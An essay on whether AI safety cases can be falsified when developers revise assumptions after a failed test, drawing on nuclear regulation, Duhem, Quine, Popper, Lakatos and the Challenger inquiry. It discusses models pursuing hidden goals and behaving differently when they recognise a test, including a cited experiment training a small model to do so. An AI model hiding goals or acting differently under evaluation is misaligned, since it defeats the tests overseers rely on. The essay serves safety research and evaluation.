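# Can an AI safety case be falsified if its assumptions can be revised after a failed test?

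## What a safety case claims and how a test can count against it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways or offshore oil platforms in Britain write safety cases for their regulators, and since about 2024 AI companies and government institutes have been working out how to write them for AI models. Each case has a core claim about the system, which the rest of the case supports. For an AI model, it might be "this model does not pursue hidden goals."

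Developers can't directly observe whether a core claim like that is true, so they test it. A test result bears on the claim only in combination with auxiliary assumptions about the test, such as "this tool detects deception." When a test goes badly, a developer can withdraw the core claim, or can keep it and reject an assumption instead. If developers may always reject an assumption, no test result could ever show that a safety case is wrong, but forbidding it entirely could force them to withdraw a sound case because of one faulty instrument.

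### Where the practice came from

Safety cases grew out of British nuclear regulation. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale caught fire. The fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, when Parliament consolidated the earlier law in the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. Under that act, nobody may operate a nuclear installation on a site without a license, and licensees must write a safety case. *UK Nuclear Safety Cases* (Brookes-Mann, 2017) explains that a license carries 36 conditions and that the safety case has to show that all radiological risks are "as low as reasonably practicable." Roughly, this means that reducing them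 further would cost grossly more than it was worth.

Other industries followed, often after a disaster. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, compared the practice in six British industries: nuclear power, petrochemicals, railways, civil aviation, defense and car making. They describe a shift from prescriptive rules, under which a company claimed safety by meeting the regulator's list of technical requirements, to goal-based rules, under which the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show that it has reached it. Goal-based rules suit industries where technology changes quickly, because the regulator doesn't have to keep updating technical requirements. They also let the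 company choose the safety argument and its assumptions.

Companies have used that freedom badly at times. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the manufacturers had produced a large safety case declaring the aircraft safe when 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called such documents self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers set out to argue that a system is safe and never ask why it might not be. He also passed on a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly about the "apologetic safety case," which takes the form "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because..." A developer whose AI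 model has just failed a test will be tempted to make the same argument, though sometimes it will be true.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, expects a safety case to lead from claims through arguments to evidence. In ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for inspectors, claims are statements that "can be shown to be true (or false) with appropriate confidence." The guide's example is that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, both in normal operation and in the faults the operator anticipates. A satisfactory case, once complete, contains no false claims. Evidence consists of the facts that support a claim: calculations, test results and operating experience. Arguments link the evidence to the claim, and the operator must state any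 assumptions there.

In June 2026, ONR replaced its old guide with *Safety cases*. The new definition of a claim no longer includes the words "or false," although the regulator says it made no fundamental change to the standards it expects. Under the new guide, operators should identify their key assumptions, give the basis for each, and show how much the conclusion depends on them. ONR's list of symptoms of a poor case includes areas of difficulty that the writers have "argued-away with weak arguments."

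The structure draws heavily on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analyzed everyday arguments in the 1950s. In Toulmin's scheme, as Hawkins sets it out, data support a claim through a warrant, which is the reason for thinking that such data bear on such a claim. Backing is the evidence for the warrant. Rebuttals are circumstances in which the claim might fail, and qualifiers indicate how strong the conclusion is. Suppose a developer cites a deception detector's clean result as evidence that a model has no hidden goals. The clean result is the data, "this tool detects deception" is the warrant, and any trials of the detector are the backing. Most auxiliary assumptions in AI safety cases are warrants of this kind. Arguments built this way are inductive, so even good evidence doesn't make the claim certain.

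The definitions in a safety case matter as much as its warrants. Hawkins works through a safety case for an insulin pump, with the top claim that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use." Notes attached to the claim specify which pump it covers and define "adequately safe" and "routine use." If the manufacturer later narrowed the definition of "routine use," the wording of the top claim would stay the same, but the claim would cover fewer uses.

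### Why AI developers and governments took it up

By early 2024 researchers and legislators were asking AI developers for evidence of safety without spelling out what it should look like. One California bill called for a "positive safety determination." To fill this gap, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, borrowed a format from British industry. They define a safety case as a developer's argument that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of use falls below some threshold, such as 0.1%. A developer can make four kinds of argument: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy and would not cause one even if it could, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. They also want auditors to keep watching after release and to revoke approval if evidence emerges that invalidates the case. To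 apply that rule, someone has to be able to tell when evidence invalidates the case and when it only discredits one of the assumptions.

The idea spread quickly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute started a research program on them in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older engineering tradition, think that much of that tradition's approach was lost in the move to AI. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. In many AI safety cases, they say, the argument is instead that a finished model is safe because its developer tested it and found no dangerous behavior. The AI cases they survey do concentrate on the decision to release. If their description is fair, AI safety cases depend more on tests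 than cases in other industries do, and so depend more on assumptions about what the tests can show.

Two sorts of test evidence come up again and again. An evaluation puts a model through tasks or staged situations and records what it does. Capability evaluations are meant to establish whether a model could do something dangerous, and alignment evaluations whether it is disposed to. Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer would use the capability kind to argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe:

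- A red team, meaning people who play the attackers, lists the ways in which the model or its users could bring one about.
- The team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plans either.
- The developer trains the model specifically to succeed at the proxy tasks, and it still fails.

Each step relies on an assumption. The proxy tasks must be necessary for the dangerous plans, the extra training must bring out whatever ability the model has, and the red team must be about as inventive as real attackers.

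Interpretability methods try to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from them. To build a probe for deception, researchers collect activations from examples they have labeled honest or deceptive, and fit a weight to each number in the list. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and flags the text if the total passes a threshold. A probe might catch deception that can't be detected from the model's words. However, it may instead be detecting some other difference between the honest and deceptive examples.

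*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the initial plan for a report on Claude Opus 4 by a team at Anthropic. The team planned to use evidence about capability to show that the model was not smart enough to commit catastrophic sabotage, and alignment evaluations, perhaps with help from interpretability, to show that it did not intend to. Intentions are much harder to establish than capability, because a model that hid its goals well would behave in most tests just like a model with no goals to hide.

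### What follows from a failed test

Write H for the core claim, A1 to An for the auxiliary assumptions, and O for the result that they jointly predict. The reasoning behind a test is then:

If H and A1 and A2 and ... and An are all true, then O.

If O fails to appear, it follows only that at least one of the statements on the left is false. The failed test would have refuted H if H alone implied O. But a claim about a model's goals implies nothing about a probe's readings without assumptions about the probe.

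A good result is even less conclusive than a bad one. If O appears, H may still be false, because a faulty test can also produce the predicted result. For example, a broken probe that never flags anything would give every model a perfect score. But a developer who is getting good results has little incentive to examine the assumptions closely, and tends to do so only once the results turn bad.

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A developer claims that its model does not pursue hidden goals. In the safety case, the developer predicts that a deception probe run over 1,000 transcripts of the model at work will flag at most 5, an allowance for false alarms. The probe flags 40.

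Bad luck is not a serious explanation. Even if the probe wrongly flags 5 honest transcripts in every 1,000 on average, the chance of 40 or more false alarms is far below one in a billion billion, provided that each false alarm is independent of the others. So something in the developer's premises is false. Besides the core claim, the prediction rests on at least three assumptions:

- A1: the probe responds to deceiving, and not to something that merely tends to accompany it.
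- A2: the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use.
- A3: honest transcripts set off the probe no more than 5 times in 1,000.

The prediction depends on four statements. Any of 15 combinations of false statements would make it fail, and the core claim is true in 7 of those combinations. The developer has four possible replies.

(a) The probe reacts to talk about deception, not to deceiving. Perhaps many of the transcripts were about fraud or spy novels.

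(b) The model recognized that it was in a test and played the part of a deceiver because the scenario seemed to call for one. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

(c) The developer redefines "hidden goal" in a way that excludes these transcripts. The new definition might count a goal only if it persists from one conversation to the next.

(d) The limit is now 50.

All four replies are logically permissible and make the safety case consistent again, but they change different parts of it. Saying that the probe reacts to talk about deception denies A1, and saying that the model played along denies A2. Both are claims about the world, and either might be true. Redefining "hidden goal" leaves the assumptions alone but changes the core claim, even though the sentence at the top of the safety case stays the same, as it would with the insulin pump. Raising the limit to 50 changes the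 prediction. This can be a legitimate correction, even though it looks like the worst of the four replies because 50 is conveniently above 40. If the developer had since run the probe on transcripts known to be honest and found about 45 false alarms in every 1,000, A3 would be wrong and the old limit would be a mistake.

So the wording of a reply does not determine whether it is a revision or a rescue. A revision changes an assumption and accepts new risks of being wrong, while a rescue changes it only to keep the core claim. Which of these replies may a developer give and still have a safety case that a future test could overturn?

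Philosophers and engineers have given four main answers. Confirmation holists hold that a test bears on the whole group of statements, so the 40 flags alone can never determine which one to give up. For the philosophers of science Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, a developer may change an assumption only if the changed case takes on a new risk of being wrong, such as by making a further prediction that could fail. Bayesians use probability to divide the blame, based on how plausible each statement was before the test and how likely 40 flags would be if it were true. Safety engineers put the burden on the developer. They hold that an unsupported assumption is already a defeater, a reason to doubt the case, and is enough to keep the system out of use even if nobody has shown the core claim to be false.

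## The holist view: a failed test never singles out one assumption

In the early 1900s, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued for confirmation holism in physics in his book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all human knowledge. Philosophers often treat the two views as one, "the Duhem-Quine thesis," despite this large difference in scope. Duhem also gave more guidance on how scientists should choose which statement to give up.

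### Duhem's argument from physics

A physicist can't read an instrument without relying on theory. Duhem contrasts this with physiology in his chapter on testing, *Physical Theory and Experiment*. A physiologist who thinks a certain nerve root controls movement in part of the body can cut it and see whether that part still moves. A physicist measuring an electric current sees only a needle on a dial, and needs a theory of electricity to infer the current. So any test of a physical theory also tests the theories behind the instruments. A deception probe is such an instrument, because a high reading indicates deception only if the developer is right about how the probe works.

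One of Duhem's examples is a famous test of what light is. Newton had supposed that light consists of tiny projectiles, which the sun and other sources throw out at great speed. The physicist François Arago saw a way to refute this:

- Suppose that light consists of projectiles.
- Suppose also that matter attracts and repels them, strongly at very short range and hardly at all farther away.
- Together with several other assumptions, this implies that water's refractive index, which measures how sharply light bends on entering it, equals the speed of light in water divided by its speed in air.
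- The index is greater than 1, so light should travel faster in water than in air.

Léon Foucault made the measurement with a rotating mirror and found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Arago concluded that the projectile hypothesis was false. In Duhem's view, Foucault had shown only that Newton's system contained an error. The error might have been in the hypothesis that light consists of projectiles, or in what Newton's followers assumed about the forces acting on those projectiles. Duhem was confident that physicists could have built a projectile theory to fit Foucault's result if they had thought it worthwhile.

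Arago also thought the result proved the rival theory, that light is a wave. A crucial experiment settles a question by eliminating every answer but one, and Duhem held that physics has none. Even if Foucault had refuted the projectile hypothesis, the wave theory would follow only if no third possibility existed, and physicists can never be sure they have listed all the possibilities. James Clerk Maxwell later proposed another one, that light is an electrical disturbance. Similarly, if a developer shows that its model did not recognize the safety test it failed, that rules out one explanation of the 40 flags but doesn't establish that the model has hidden goals.

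### Quine's extension

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, went much further, arguing that experience tests the whole of science together, including mathematics and logic. Any statement "can be held true come what may" if people are willing to change enough of their other beliefs. Someone who sees something that contradicts a belief could keep the belief by claiming to have hallucinated, or even by amending the laws of logic. People might also have reason to give up any statement at all. In practice, they change their existing beliefs as little as they can and look for simplicity, and Quine regarded both habits as pragmatic.

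Gillies (1993), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, thinks that not every test involves the whole of science. Astronomers who calculate a planet's orbit, for example, make no assumptions about how bees produce honey. Quine himself later wrote that "chunks" of theory are enough to yield a prediction. Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, argues that this was a change of emphasis, and that Quine still thought every test involves the whole of science, but only in a legalistic and uninteresting sense. For a safety case, it is more useful to consider the smaller group of assumptions behind a prediction. The prediction of at most 5 flags depends on the core claim, the three assumptions about the probe and the model, and perhaps some routine matters such as whether the software ran correctly.

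### A modest thesis and a strong one

Holists can mean two different things. The modest thesis is that when a group of statements yields a false prediction, logic alone can't show which of them is false. The strong thesis is that any claim can always be saved from a failed prediction by some reasonable change to the assumptions. A developer defending its core claim would like the strong thesis to be true. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem never held the strong thesis and that it doesn't follow from what he did hold.

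Two episodes from astronomy, which Gillies recounts, illustrate the modest thesis. Uranus did not follow the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption about how many planets there are and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. In 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position. Mercury's orbit also differed from the calculated one, by about 41 seconds of arc per century. Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun, but nobody could find it. This time the error was in Newton's theory. Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, accounted for about 43 seconds without an extra planet. Astronomers could not have told from the failed predictions alone which one required a new planet and which a new theory.

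The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that scientists treat the claim they are testing differently from the assumptions they rely on. In his example, as Verhaegh describes it, a woman who takes a pregnancy test may decide that the result is a false positive, but it would be unreasonable for her to change her mind about how reliable such tests are in general because of one result. Finding out how reliable they are would require a different experiment. Verhaegh replies that holists can accept all of this, because their point is about logic and they never denied that people have other good grounds for choosing which assumption to revise.

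Adolf Grünbaum's objection is aimed at the strong thesis. With H and O as before, and A for all the assumptions together, the developer's situation is:

(H and A) implies O, but the result is not-O.

To save H and still account for what happened, the developer needs a new set of assumptions, A′, such that:

(H and A′) implies not-O.

A suitable A′ always exists if anything counts as an assumption, because the developer could just add "if the model has no hidden goals, the probe will flag 40 transcripts." One also always exists if people may change what words mean. In Grünbaum's example, someone claims that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans, sees people drink it without harm, and rescues the claim by using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic. Allowing such tricks makes the strong thesis true but trivial. If they are ruled out, the thesis needs a proof that a suitable A′ exists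 for every claim and every result, which no one has given.

Sometimes a good A′ exists. Duhem describes Otto Wiener's experiment to refute Franz Neumann's hypothesis about the direction in which polarized light vibrates. If Neumann was right, a beam and its reflection should have produced alternating light and dark bands, but Wiener found none. Wiener had assumed, however, that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis survives if intensity depends on the average potential energy instead. Poincaré had to find that replacement, though, and could not have inferred from logic that one existed.

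Quine largely gave way in a 1962 letter to Grünbaum, which Verhaegh quotes. He wrote that the thesis was "probably trivial" as he had used it, and that he had never put it forward as interesting in itself. He also doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between changing a word's meaning and changing a belief about the world, so the buttermilk trick did not worry him much.

*Demystifying Underdetermination* (Laudan, 1990) argues that anyone can make a claim consistent with a bad result by deleting the assumption that linked them, but that it is much harder to find a replacement that would have led people to expect the result. Even a replacement that does this may not be worth believing, because a theory can imply a result without gaining any support from it. The holists have settled only what is logically possible, so a developer can fairly cite them to show that a failed test does not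 strictly refute its core claim, but not to show that the claim is still reasonable to believe.

### Good sense

Duhem held that logic alone can't settle which assumption to revise after a failed test, so scientists also need a faculty of judgment he called "good sense." Suppose two physicists' theory fails a test. One keeps the fundamental hypotheses and adds corrections, while the other throws out a fundamental hypothesis and starts again. Neither has made a logical mistake, but onlookers may reasonably find the second physicist hasty if a small correction would have been enough, or the first one stubborn if the corrections keep piling up. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory of light with one correction after another, and gave it up after Foucault's measurement. He could have kept defending it without contradicting himself, but Duhem thought that would have shown a lack of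 good sense.

Duhem's appeal to good sense is a believable description of how scientists behave, but it gives a regulator little help. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague, that people don't all come to it at the same time, and that both sides in a dispute usually claim to have it. A regulator who rejects a safety case has to give reasons that the company can examine and answer, and saying that the company's reply lacks good sense is not such a reason. Duhem expected the better side to win eventually, but a regulator may have to decide before a model's release date. Duhem also warned that nothing clouds good sense more than "passions and interests," and asked for an impartial judge. The developer usually knows the model best but also has the most to lose if the core claim is abandoned.

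Duhem's own scientific judgment is not reassuring either. Gillies notes that he rejected atomism, Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's relativity, and in 1915 blamed relativity on the defects of the German mind. Yet his philosophy easily allowed for a revolution like Einstein's. Gillies concludes that good sense is real but more a problem to investigate than a solution.

### The four replies to the 40 flags

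Under the modest thesis, the 40 flags don't rule out any of the developer's four replies, or the possibility that the core claim is false. The strong thesis would guarantee the developer at least one reasonable reply, but nobody has proved that thesis, so each reply needs its own evidence.

The simplest way for the developer to argue that the probe reacts to talk about deception is to drop A1, the assumption that the probe responds to the act of deceiving. This removes the contradiction because the developer no longer predicts anything about the flags. But Laudan points out that deleting an assumption also removes its support for other claims. If the developer had cited earlier clean results from the same probe, those would no longer count either. To do better, the developer needs a replacement such as "the probe flags transcripts about fraud or spying, and about 40 of these 1,000 are about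 fraud or spying." Anyone can check this by reading the transcripts and counting. If only three are about those subjects, this replacement fails, and there may not be a better one.

The reply that the model recognized the test and did what it seemed to invite has a similar drawback. If the model behaves differently in tests, its good results are doubtful too.

Redefining "hidden goal" is the buttermilk trick, or close to it. A holist who agrees with Quine about meaning might answer that scientists often improve their definitions and learn something by doing so, and the same may be true here. But the regulator is approving a model for a stated use and needs to know whether the claim it relied on now covers less.

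The easiest change to construct is to raise the limit in A3 to 50 false alarms in 1,000. The revised case then correctly predicts that the probe will flag no more than 50 transcripts. But the developer chose that number after seeing the result, so, by Laudan's point about support, the result is no evidence for it. A separate run on transcripts known to be honest could provide some evidence. Even then, the test would be weaker, since a model that deceived in 40 of the 1,000 transcripts might now pass.

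### Different dispositions, identical test results

Duhem and Quine were mostly concerned with tests that fail. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, published in February, proves a theorem about tests that a model passes. In this framework an "alignment hypothesis" specifies how a model would behave in every possible interaction, for instance because of the goals it has. The theorem has three assumptions:

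- The evaluator observes only the model's behavior, and only in a finite set of interactions.
- Under some of the possible hypotheses, the model's behavior depends on a signal that correlates with being tested.
- At least two different hypotheses predict the same behavior in all the tested interactions and different behavior elsewhere.

Therefore, no behavioral test limited to those interactions can distinguish the two hypotheses. A transcript's probability depends on the evaluator's moves, the signal and the model's responses. The first two follow the same probabilities under both hypotheses, and by the third assumption so do the responses. Each possible transcript therefore has the same probability under both, so no method of scoring transcripts can do better than guessing.

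Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent crossing a grid that contains deadly lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in ordinary use. One agent always avoids the lava. Another follows the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Both do equally well in the tests. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signaled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces them.

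The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two hypotheses agree on everything the evaluator can see, the evaluator obviously can't separate them, and this would hold even for a model that couldn't detect that it was in a test. The signal matters because it makes the third assumption easier to believe. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as conditional and says behavioral tests are still useful because they can uncover violations. The two hypotheses also need not be equally believable, since an evaluator may have other reasons to think one of them far-fetched, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

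A further result in the paper limits how far behavior in tests and in use can diverge. Let I be the amount of information that the model's inputs carry about whether it is in a test, and let V be the largest possible difference between test and use in the probability of any action or set of actions. Then:

V ≤ √(2I)

If I is 0.005 in natural-log units, V is at most 0.1. Developers can therefore narrow the gap by making tests more like ordinary use, but a difference of 0.1 is still large if the action is catastrophic.

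The theorem applies only to evidence from behavior. Two models can produce identical text from different internal computations, and a tool that reads those computations might tell them apart. The 40 flags come from a probe that reads the model's activations, so the theorem does not show that they are uninformative. Santos-Grueiro accepts that interpretability might distinguish such models, but considers it an open problem to establish that a given internal feature corresponds to robust alignment. Duhem's argument applies here too. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without dissecting them, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take out each wheel and examine it. Interpretability researchers can open up the model, as a watchmaker would, but they still need a theory of what the parts do.

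## The view of Popper and Lakatos: a revision must risk something new

Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count as showing it to be wrong. He agreed with the holists that logic can't stop anyone from saving a theory after a failed test. Popper (1959), in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, therefore proposed rules of method under which scientists decide in advance not to save a theory in certain ways. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, thought that a single change to a theory was too little to judge by, so he looked at a whole series of changes.

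### Popper's rules

Popper argued with an imaginary conventionalist, someone who thinks people choose the laws of nature the way they choose definitions. A conventionalist calls a clock accurate only if it agrees with the laws of mechanics, so no clock reading could refute those laws. Popper could find no inconsistency in this, but he objected that conventionalists learn nothing from a surprising experiment because they treat it as a nuisance to explain away.

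Popper concluded that nobody can tell whether a theory is falsifiable by analyzing its logical form, since one person may use the same sentences as a testable theory and another as a set of definitions. Whether it is falsifiable depends on what people do when a prediction fails. If Popper was right, a regulator can't establish that a safety case is falsifiable just by reading it. The regulator also needs to know how the developer will respond to a bad result, ideally in writing before the test. Popper wanted the same from scientists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes him as writing that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand."

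In section 19 of the book Popper lists four ways of saving a theory, which he calls conventionalist stratagems, and in section 20 he gives a rule against each:

- People add an ad hoc hypothesis that absorbs the bad result. Popper's rule is that a new hypothesis must make the whole system more testable.
- They change a definition. Popper allows this if the change is useful, but the result counts as a new system, and scientists have to examine it again from the start. He forbids anyone to change the use of a word on the quiet.
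- They doubt the experimenter, who may have been careless or even lying. If other people can repeat the experiment, Popper says, scientists must either accept the result or reject it on the strength of counter-experiments.
- They doubt the theorist, and say that a cleverer one will someday derive the awkward result from the old theory. Scientists may ignore this until somebody produces the derivation.

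A developer who says that future interpretability research will surely explain the 40 flags is using the last of these. Popper didn't think his list was complete. He added that when scientists find that someone has rescued a system this way, they should test it again and be ready to reject it.

The central rule is that a new auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if adding it "does not diminish the degree of falsifiability or testability" of the system "but, on the contrary, increases it." By testability Popper meant how much a theory rules out. A theory's potential falsifiers are the possible observation reports that contradict it, and a theory with none is not falsifiable. An acceptable auxiliary hypothesis adds potential falsifiers. Popper's example was Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, according to which no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. It rules out many arrangements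 of electrons that physicists would otherwise have had to allow.

Popper held that a few stray observations don't falsify a theory. Falsification requires a reproducible effect that other people could in principle check, so scientists may attribute a single measurement to error if nobody can repeat it. The developer with 40 flags can't dismiss them as errors straight away, because it can run the model again and collect another 1,000 transcripts. If the flags don't come back, something was probably wrong with the first run, but if about 40 turn up again, the developer has to explain them.

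Popper's stratagems are now usually called "immunizing stratagems," a name that goes back to the German philosopher Hans Albert, who wrote in the 1960s about how people make doctrines immune to criticism. Popper adopted the word and credited Albert. In a 1974 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wrote that Marxism had "immunized itself" against the failure of its predictions. Marxists had predicted that revolution would come first in the most developed economies, but it came in less developed ones. In Popper's view, they explained such failures away without predicting anything new. For example, they might blame counter-revolutionaries for the survival of capitalism without saying which counter-revolutionary actions had caused it.

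### Neptune and Vulcan

Popper's rule can't distinguish between the hypotheses of Neptune and Vulcan, the planet Le Verrier proposed in 1859, because both told observers where to look. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, points out that both were also ad hoc in the everyday sense, since astronomers devised them to explain an orbit that didn't match predictions, but he sees nothing wrong with that. The difference is that observers found Neptune, while years of searching near the Sun during eclipses turned up no Vulcan. Worrall concludes that Popper cared too much about whether a revision makes new predictions and too little about whether any of them come true. A developer who blames the probe and proposes a way to check has made a testable prediction, as Le Verrier did with Vulcan, but hasn't yet shown that it is true.

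Worrall gives Immanuel Velikovsky as an example of pure rescue. Velikovsky claimed that a comet had passed close to the Earth in biblical times, parting the Red Sea and bringing down the walls of Jericho. Some other cultures that kept good records at the time mention no such catastrophe. Velikovsky replied that the trauma had caused "collective amnesia" in these cultures. He attributed amnesia to exactly those cultures whose records omitted the catastrophe. This made the theory fit the records again but gave historians nothing further to look for.

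Grünbaum also found a technical problem with Popper's rule. To say that one theory is more testable than another, Popper needed a way to compare their content. The obvious way, requiring the new theory to imply everything the old one did and something more, would not count even the discovery of Neptune as an advance. The astronomers' old system implied that there was no planet beyond Uranus, and the new one contradicts that, so neither implies everything the other does. Popper offered six definitions, and Grünbaum showed that five of them fail.

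Worrall accepts this and suggests a repair. The revised system should make at least one correct prediction that the old system did not, and the prediction must be about something other than the data used to make the revision. The second condition rules out cases like Velikovsky's. His revised theory correctly implies that the silent cultures left no records of a catastrophe, but he had used that fact to decide which cultures had amnesia.

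### A hypothesis that only looked untestable

Popper's own example of a bad auxiliary turned out to be a mistake. In the 1880s physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the ether, much as sound travels through air. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it. Giovanelli (2017), in *Lorentz Contraction vs. Einstein Contraction*, describes the apparatus: it split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles, and reflected them back to the start. Let L be the length of each arm, v the Earth's speed through the ether and c the speed of light. According to the ether theory, the round trips should take:

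along the motion: 2L / [c(1 − v²/c²)]

across the motion: 2L / [c√(1 − v²/c²)]

The trip along the direction of motion takes slightly longer, so the recombined beams' interference pattern should shift when the apparatus turns. Michelson and Morley saw no shift of the size they expected.

George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz each proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink in their direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²). At the Earth's orbital speed, the shrinkage is about five parts in a billion. This would make light's round-trip time along the direction of motion equal to its round-trip time across it, so the expected difference disappears. Nobody could measure the shrinkage with a ruler, because the ruler would shrink too. Popper wrote that the hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and served only to restore agreement with experiment.

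In 1959 Grünbaum showed that it did have falsifiable consequences. Suppose that the arms have different lengths, L₁ and L₂. Even with the contraction, the two round trips should then differ by:

2(L₁ − L₂) / [c√(1 − v²/c²)]

This depends on v, the Earth's speed through the ether, which should vary as the planet spins and travels around the Sun, so the pattern should slowly drift. In 1932 Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike reported that they had found no such drift using an apparatus with unequal arms. The contraction hypothesis, taken alone, was testable and false. Popper conceded the mistake in a footnote, but added that the hypothesis was still less testable than Einstein's special relativity and could illustrate degrees of being ad hoc.

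Laymon (1980) disagrees with Grünbaum, arguing in *Independent Testability* that the two experiments don't differ enough for the second to count as an independent test. Philosophers disagree about this even though the hypothesis is a single equation and both experiments are famous, so regulators should expect arguments over what counts as a new test of a probe.

Lorentz also had a physical reason for his proposal, as Giovanelli explains. He thought that electromagnetic forces held solid bodies together and that motion through the ether would affect those forces. So the hypothesis was less arbitrary than it looked, and it was testable, although the experiment with unequal arms came more than 40 years after FitzGerald's proposal. A regulator who can't see how to test a revised assumption shouldn't conclude that no test exists, and would do better to ask the developer, who has more reason to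 find one. But the regulator should give the revised assumption no credit until someone finds a test.

Credit can also come in degrees. Ancient astronomers explained why Mars sometimes seems to move backward by having it ride on a small circle, an epicycle, that travels around a larger one. Although epicycles are often cited as the classic ad hoc fix, Worrall notes that they also correctly predicted that Mars should be brightest in the middle of its backward motion. He gives more credit to Copernicus's theory, which implies both facts without any adjustment because the Earth periodically overtakes Mars. A regulator could compare explanations of the 40 flags in the same way. Someone who suspected from the start that the model had hidden goals would have expected extra flags and would not need to adjust their explanation.

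### The Challenger O-rings

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, describes how officials had reasoned about earlier warnings.

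The engineers had not designed the O-rings to erode, but hot gas had eroded them on several flights. On one flight in 1985, the erosion went one-third of the way through the radius of a ring. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three." Feynman compared this to a new bridge on which a crack appears under the expected load. If the crack goes a third of the way through a beam, the design has failed and the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, even though it is still standing.

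The officials' core claim was that the joint was safe to fly. They had assumed that the rings wouldn't erode. When the rings eroded, the officials assumed instead that a ring could erode some way without failing. By Popper's rule this change went in the wrong direction, because any erosion would have counted against the old assumption but only very deep erosion would count against the new one. Evidence that could refute the revised case had become hard to tell apart from the accident the case was meant to rule out.

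The officials backed their revision with a mathematical model of the erosion, but Feynman was not impressed. Its makers assumed that erosion varied as the 0.58 power of the heat because that gave the best fit to data on a similar material, even though the data points lay as far as a factor of two above and below the curve. They then adjusted other numbers until the model agreed with the erosion already seen. By Worrall's standard, this agreement doesn't support the model, because they had used the same erosion to build it. A model that could predict which joints would erode on the next flight, and how deeply, would have been much more useful. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, management neither recommended redesigning the joint nor called for grounding the shuttle until the problem was solved.

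Feynman found the same habit in the certification of the shuttle's main engines, which had not caused the accident. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. When cracks kept appearing, officials proposed to count only a completely fractured blade, and Feynman remarked that "with this definition no engine has yet failed." He admitted that the reasoning behind the new definition might be sound, because if cracks always grow slowly, inspectors can find them between flights and replace the blades in time. But somebody had to test whether cracks always grow slowly before relying on that assumption.

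### Lakatos's research programs

Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, thought that scientists following Popper's rules would still give up on theories too quickly. He argued that every theory has known exceptions, so scientists who dropped a theory whenever a reproducible effect contradicted it would soon have none left. He proposed judging research programs instead of single theories. A program is a series of theories that share a hard core, the claims that its scientists have agreed not to give up. A protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the hard core, and when a prediction fails, the scientists change something in the belt. In the invented safety case, the claim that the model has no hidden goals would be the hard core, and the assumptions about the probe and the test would be the belt.

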